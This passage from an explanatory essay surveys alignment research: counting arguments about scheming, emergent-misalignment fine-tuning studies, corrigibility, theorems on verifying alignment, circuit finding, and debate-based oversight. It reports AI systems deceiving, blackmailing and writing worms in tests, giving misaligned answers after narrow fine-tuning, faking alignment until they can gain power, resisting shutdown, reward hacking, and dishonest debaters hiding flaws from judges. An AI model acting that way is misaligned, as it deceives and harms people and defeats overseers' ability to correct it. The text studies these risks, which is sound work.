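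Carlsmith also thought that training might favour non-schemers because scheming takes extra reasoning. If a model can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence before it has to answer, and uses ten of them to decide to play along with its training, it loses 0.1% of its time. By his estimate, a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a large model's weights, so a schemer with a simpler goal saves no more than that. Carlsmith guessed that the lost time would outweigh the saving, but called this a toy calculation of unclear relevance to real models. Ten extra steps would matter less to a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

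In the comments on the 2026 post about Bertrand's paradox, one commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, however it is described, unless the description has friendliness built in. The post's author answered that of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Mice have legs because evolution does not choose DNA sequences at random.

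Earlier in the exchange, the same commenter had made up some numbers for illustration. If random weights happened to produce a superintelligence, the chance that it would be friendly would be 1 in 10^9,999. Training it first on human text would raise that to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The final estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training, just as the dates in the Go forecasts depended mostly on beliefs about search.

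### A good score does not identify the goal

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay also discussed an experiment, published by Langosco and colleagues in 2023, in which a program learned to play a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, and because both habits earned full marks, the difference did not show in its training score. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the program learned to collect it.

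Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the first result, since training produced a goal nobody intended. Their critics can point to the second, since the program learned the intended rule even though countless strange ones would also fit the randomised episodes. The fix worked because the researchers knew which feature of the game was misleading and could change it.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence of what training produces. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

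*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct answers, subtly wrong answers and obviously wrong ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

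The size of the effect varies. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness, and 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. It also fine-tuned open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, and counted an effect as consistent only if it appeared in two separate runs. It cites work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B.

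*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and alignment fell in all four models. Models that started out better aligned tended to decline more, with a correlation of −0.60, perhaps partly because a model that already scores badly has less room to fall.

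Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to test whether the same fine-tuning could reach a different solution. They found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. They could also use the original model's internal response to a test question to predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. The outcome therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

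Another experiment suggests that the misaligned models keep their concept of honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The researchers then used two variants of activation steering to push the fine-tuned model, as it wrote, toward a pattern of internal activity that represents honesty in the original model.

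| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After risky financial advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Pushed toward honesty, variant 1 | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Pushed toward honesty, variant 2 | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The push made the model more honest than it was originally, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers. The pattern came from the model before fine-tuning and still worked afterwards, so the bad advice had not disrupted the model's representation of honesty.

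These results suggest that training is not a random draw from all possible goals. Training on insecure code could have produced many odd habits, but the models drifted toward deception and other behaviour that people recognise as bad. Concepts learned from human text seem to shape what training produces. Critics of counting arguments can therefore hope that good behaviour learned in training will also spread beyond the examples.

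Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody intended the wider change, and that a model's score on the coding task would not have revealed it. They expect an AI's unusual behaviour in rare situations to matter more as it becomes more capable. On another page of their companion, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they accept that current models are helpful or harmless to most users most of the time. They also list worrying exceptions, including tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers).

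Carlsmith mentioned a similar oddity in the 2025 talk. A model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task kept breaking into phrases like "they parted illusions". He thought this gave some impression of an alien mind, but argued that anyone who counts such failures as evidence must also count the good behaviour of most assistants.

Emergent misalignment provides little evidence about scheming in particular. The fine-tuned models openly gave bad answers to the researchers' questions, whereas a schemer would give good answers until it had a chance to gain power.

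### Whether a safe AI needs exactly the right goals

In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith also questioned whether the target is as small as the counting arguments assume. He worked at Anthropic by then but was speaking for himself. He found it plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives, but he did not think disaster follows from that.

He drew a comparison with image classifiers. A small change to a photograph of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. The classifier is alien in that sense, but that doesn't make it useless. Strange motives imply that an AI will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but a catastrophe requires it to do so on inputs that matter, and in a way that involves taking power.

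Carlsmith traced the demand that an AI have perfect values to an assumption that it will rule the world. If an AI reshapes everything according to its goals, a small error in them could be disastrous, as *Value is Fragile* argues. Carlsmith would also distrust a human with that much power. Developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it or shut it down, which is called corrigibility. He knew of no argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way value is supposed to be.

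The main obstacle he saw is that an AI that creatively and persistently pursues a long-term outcome has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever the outcome is. This is true for such a wide range of long-term goals that it hardly matters how one weights them. Whether the AI would resist shutdown depends on whether training gives it long-term goals of this kind at all, and whether training also gives it a reason not to resist. We can't determine either by counting goals.

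### Human values and the four conditions

The large number of possible goals does not settle whether alignment is hard, just as the large number of Go positions did not settle whether computers could play Go well. But Go programs could play well without searching most positions because the game met four conditions, and alignment does not clearly meet all of them. The failure of the size argument in Go is therefore not evidence that alignment is easy.

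Regularity is the most favourable of the four. Assistants follow instructions unlike any in their training, and can do so in other languages even when the training instructions were in English, as one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out. Emergent misalignment also suggests that models group good and bad behaviour roughly as people do.

The largest difference from Go is the success signal, because no rule settles whether an action is good in the way that the rules of Go settle who won. Developers rely on people or other AI models to judge a system's behaviour, and these judges can disagree, miss subtle errors or prefer an answer that only sounds right. Even a perfect judge of behaviour would give the same score to a scheming model and an honest one that acted identically. Telling them apart would require evidence of each model's reasons, perhaps from its internal activity.

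Developers can produce plenty of training data for ordinary requests, but not for the situations that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most. They cannot repeatedly give a powerful AI a real chance to escape human control and train it on the result. They can simulate such a chance, but Carlsmith noted that a scheming AI would have reason to check whether the chance was real. In Go, by contrast, a practice game has the same rules as a real one.

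How much the worst case matters depends on whether people can correct mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a million important decisions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If people can notice and repair the damage, they should expect to do so about once, but if a single failure lets the AI escape control permanently, disaster is more likely than not. KataGo's developer could retrain the program after each attack, but people could not retrain an AI that had escaped their control.

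## Theorems that alignment is hard or undecidable

Some researchers have proved theorems about how hard it is to align an AI system, or to check that one is aligned. Like the theorem about n × n chess, these results concern arbitrary programs or worst cases. Van Rooij's argument went wrong by applying such a result directly to one particular task. But the worst case matters more in alignment than in games. A Go program can usually ignore positions that rarely arise, whereas an attacker, or a capable system with aims of its own, has a reason to look for the rare input that makes a safeguard fail.

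### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Never giving a harmful answer is one such property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume there is a perfect judge, a program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. They call an AI aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

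Suppose a verifier could read any AI's code and always say correctly whether it is aligned. Someone could then write an AI that works like this:

1. It runs the verifier on its own code.
2. If the verifier answers "aligned", the AI gives an output that the judge rejects.
3. If the verifier answers "misaligned", the AI gives only outputs that the judge accepts.

The verifier is wrong about this AI whatever it answers, so no such verifier can exist.

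The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is aligned. For example, if the judge accepts "I don't know" as an answer to anything, a program that always gives that answer is easy to check. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, joined only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to check it afterward.

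An ordinary neural network already falls outside the theorem, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its inputs have a limited length, one could in principle run it on all of them and show each output to the judge. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as the system produces it and replace any output that fails with a standard harmless one. Every released output then passes, whatever the input, and the judge only has to check outputs for inputs that people actually send.

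This works for any AI that always stops, but an agent, which runs a model in a loop, might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps, or a reward that falls with time, such as R − αe^(βt). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty would outweigh a maximum reward of 1,000 by step 70. The counter is safer, since the penalty only affects a system that pursues the reward. Full verification also requires the designer to limit the inputs, because a program that always stops may still accept inputs of any length, and no algorithm can check all programs of that kind.

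Undecidability is therefore not a barrier for a system designed to stop and to have its outputs checked. Writing the judge is the hard part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because alignment lacks Go's exact success signal. A filter lets through whatever its judge wrongly accepts, and an attacker who can send many inputs will look for those mistakes.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

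Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (published in final form as Nayebi 2026, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*), asked how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what they want. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, and they may fail with a small probability δ.

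Nayebi proved that in the worst case the agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Roughly speaking, each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits to settle one objective, and nothing they learn about it helps with the next.

With 10 agents, 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives 100 × 100 × 6.6, or about 66,000 bits, ignoring the unknown constant factor. That is 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is enormous, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, that means 2^100, or about 10^30, objectives. Nobody could hold that many unrelated opinions, since a human brain has only about 10^14 or 10^15 connections between its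 cells. People judge new situations by applying views they already have, so their objectives have a regularity that the worst case lacks.

A stronger bound, M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), includes the number of states D and the distance ν between the agents' starting beliefs. For two agents, one objective, 2^100 states and ν = 0.1, it gives about 5 × 10^29 bits. This bound applies to agents who first work out shared beliefs covering all the states and change their minds only gradually with each message. They are in effect filling in a table with one entry per state, which is how a program that can't generalise would have to learn Go.

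Nayebi gives an example for agents with limited computing power. Two agents who start with the same beliefs need to agree on one objective, with ε and δ both set to a very lenient 1/2. The formula gives the number of steps as a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. But this is an upper limit for one method, just as Shannon's 10^120 was the amount of work for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement requires nearly that many steps.

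Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, where an AI scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large space of states. The proof involves two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^−D, where D is the number of states, so they need about e^D samples to detect the difference by sampling. With 50 states, that is 5 × 10^21 samples, or about 160,000 years at a billion per second. Such a small difference changes the agents' average estimates by a similarly small amount, so it wouldn't matter in most tasks, but it would if the rare state were a catastrophe that somebody could bring about deliberately.

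Nayebi recommends agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would do most harm. A companion paper proposes five objectives for a corrigible AI, ranked so that no amount of success at its task can make up for resisting shutdown. The theorem is a good reason not to write down every human value separately, but it does not rule out learning values from examples.

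### Verifying a neural network

Many neural networks are built from units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Verifying such a network means showing that no input in a given range makes its output break a given rule. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check whether a proposed input breaks the rule.

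The proof turns logical constraints into a network. In a simplified version, let x be any number from 0 to 1. Two units can compute

max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x)

which equals 1/2 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring that value makes x a yes-or-no variable. The constraint "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 otherwise. Whether some input gives every output its required value is then the same question as whether the constraints have a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

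Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the rest of the verification problem is easy. A network of 300 units has 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns, but the verifier in *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) rarely has to go through many of them. It first lets some units' outputs disagree with their inputs, then repairs them. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when the repairs don't solve the problem, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that it often never has to. Like alpha-beta pruning, this method still gives an exact answer.

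Katz and colleagues tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The prototype's networks have 300 units each. The method could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could. Verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something narrow, such as that slight changes to one particular photograph won't alter its label.

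Verification resembles solving a game, because it has to cover the worst case. Engineers can keep verification manageable by making the safety-critical network small, as in collision avoidance. But for a large language model, nobody can write "never helps with a crime" as a formula about the model's outputs, so even a fast enough verifier would have no statement to prove.

### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

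Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a scheming model from an honest one, so some researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a small group of units that produces a particular behaviour. A network of 1,000 units has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible groups. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, including some that accept an approximate answer.

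Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is computationally hard, but an easier version may be enough. Suppose the units are removed one at a time, in any order. The full network shows the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single unit destroys it. A program can find such a point by testing the network with half the units removed, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. For 1,000 units this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one unit it needs, although it may also contain many useless ones.

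These theorems cover arbitrary networks, including ones designed to be confusing, and trained networks may be more regular. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Their larger problem is checking whether a circuit is correct, since one that matches the full network on every input they test might differ on others. Some methods now produce circuits with provable guarantees, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does, but each guarantee covers only the property and inputs that somebody specified.

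### Debate as a way to avoid searching the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to judge answers that are too complicated for a person to check. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a human decides who wins. Training rewards the winner.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates its proposal with Go. A novice can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, the first can answer the reply, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. The reasons the move is good are spread across the whole game tree, and the novice sees only one line through it. If both players are strong, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree.

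The same idea can give an exact answer, for example when counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2^20, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

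Irving and colleagues proved that debate works for every problem in PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is in this class if the length of the game is limited. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when two agents arguing for different digits took turns choosing the pixels.

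Judging a debate may take very little time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation whose simple steps each combine two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes 20 bits for a calculation of about a million steps, and then three more bits to check it. For a billion steps, the total is 33 bits.

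All of this relies on strong debaters. KataGo plays badly around rings of stones, and an opponent that knows this can beat it even when KataGo is winning. A debater with a similar weakness could lose while defending the truth.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The main known obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can tell which is false.

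For example, let N be a 600-digit product of two secret primes. Alice claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that N is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To find a false one he would have to factor N, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the rules make him choose one claim to challenge, he has roughly a 1% chance of choosing a false one, and then perhaps 1% again when Alice divides that range. The theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power.

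*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, and Alice has to pick one claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins. The paper proves that Bob can always produce good enough estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

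Some true arguments also fail under this method. Suppose an argument depends on 100 claims all being true, and Bob assigns each a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, these estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are true, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is wrong. The method therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities shift slightly. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

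The most recent version of the theory drops the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice defends a claim by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject back it. If she lists 66 papers and at most 49 really back the claim, then at least 17 of the 66 don't, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she lists only 50, her majority could depend on a single paper that doesn't back the claim, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

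Each claim can depend on further claims, down to a depth d at which a person can judge them directly. The table compares the number of claims at the bottom of the full tree with the average number of random lines Bob needs to catch a lie, if he has a 1 in 4 chance at each level.

| Depth | Claims in the full tree | Random lines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
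| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 |

At depth 3, 300 random lines would have about a 99% chance of catching a false claim. This result holds for each question, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing an unusual one, whereas the 2025 method guaranteed honesty only on average. The number of lines needed still grows exponentially with depth, and Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with no pattern linking one answer to another. A better method would have to use regularities in how people judge, much as Go programs used regularities in the game.

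The theory also assumes a reliable success signal. A person must judge the final claim correctly, and one debater must be trying to tell the truth. Experiments with language models debating before a weaker model as judge have shown some gains in accuracy, but they can't show that both assumptions would hold for much more capable systems.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a truthful debater. Earlier theorems show that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that rely on black-box judgements, so the paper covers only computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. A single AI commits to an answer for every judgement. If the final result is false, more than that share of its answers must be wrong, and a random sample will probably include one. If that share is 1%,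 a sample of 300 answers has about a 5% chance of including no wrong ones.

The checker also resets the AI to a saved state before each question, so its answers cannot depend on the other questions. This works only if the AI keeps no memory outside the saved state. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, the checker typically needed about 76 judgements, even for a computation that used 67 million.
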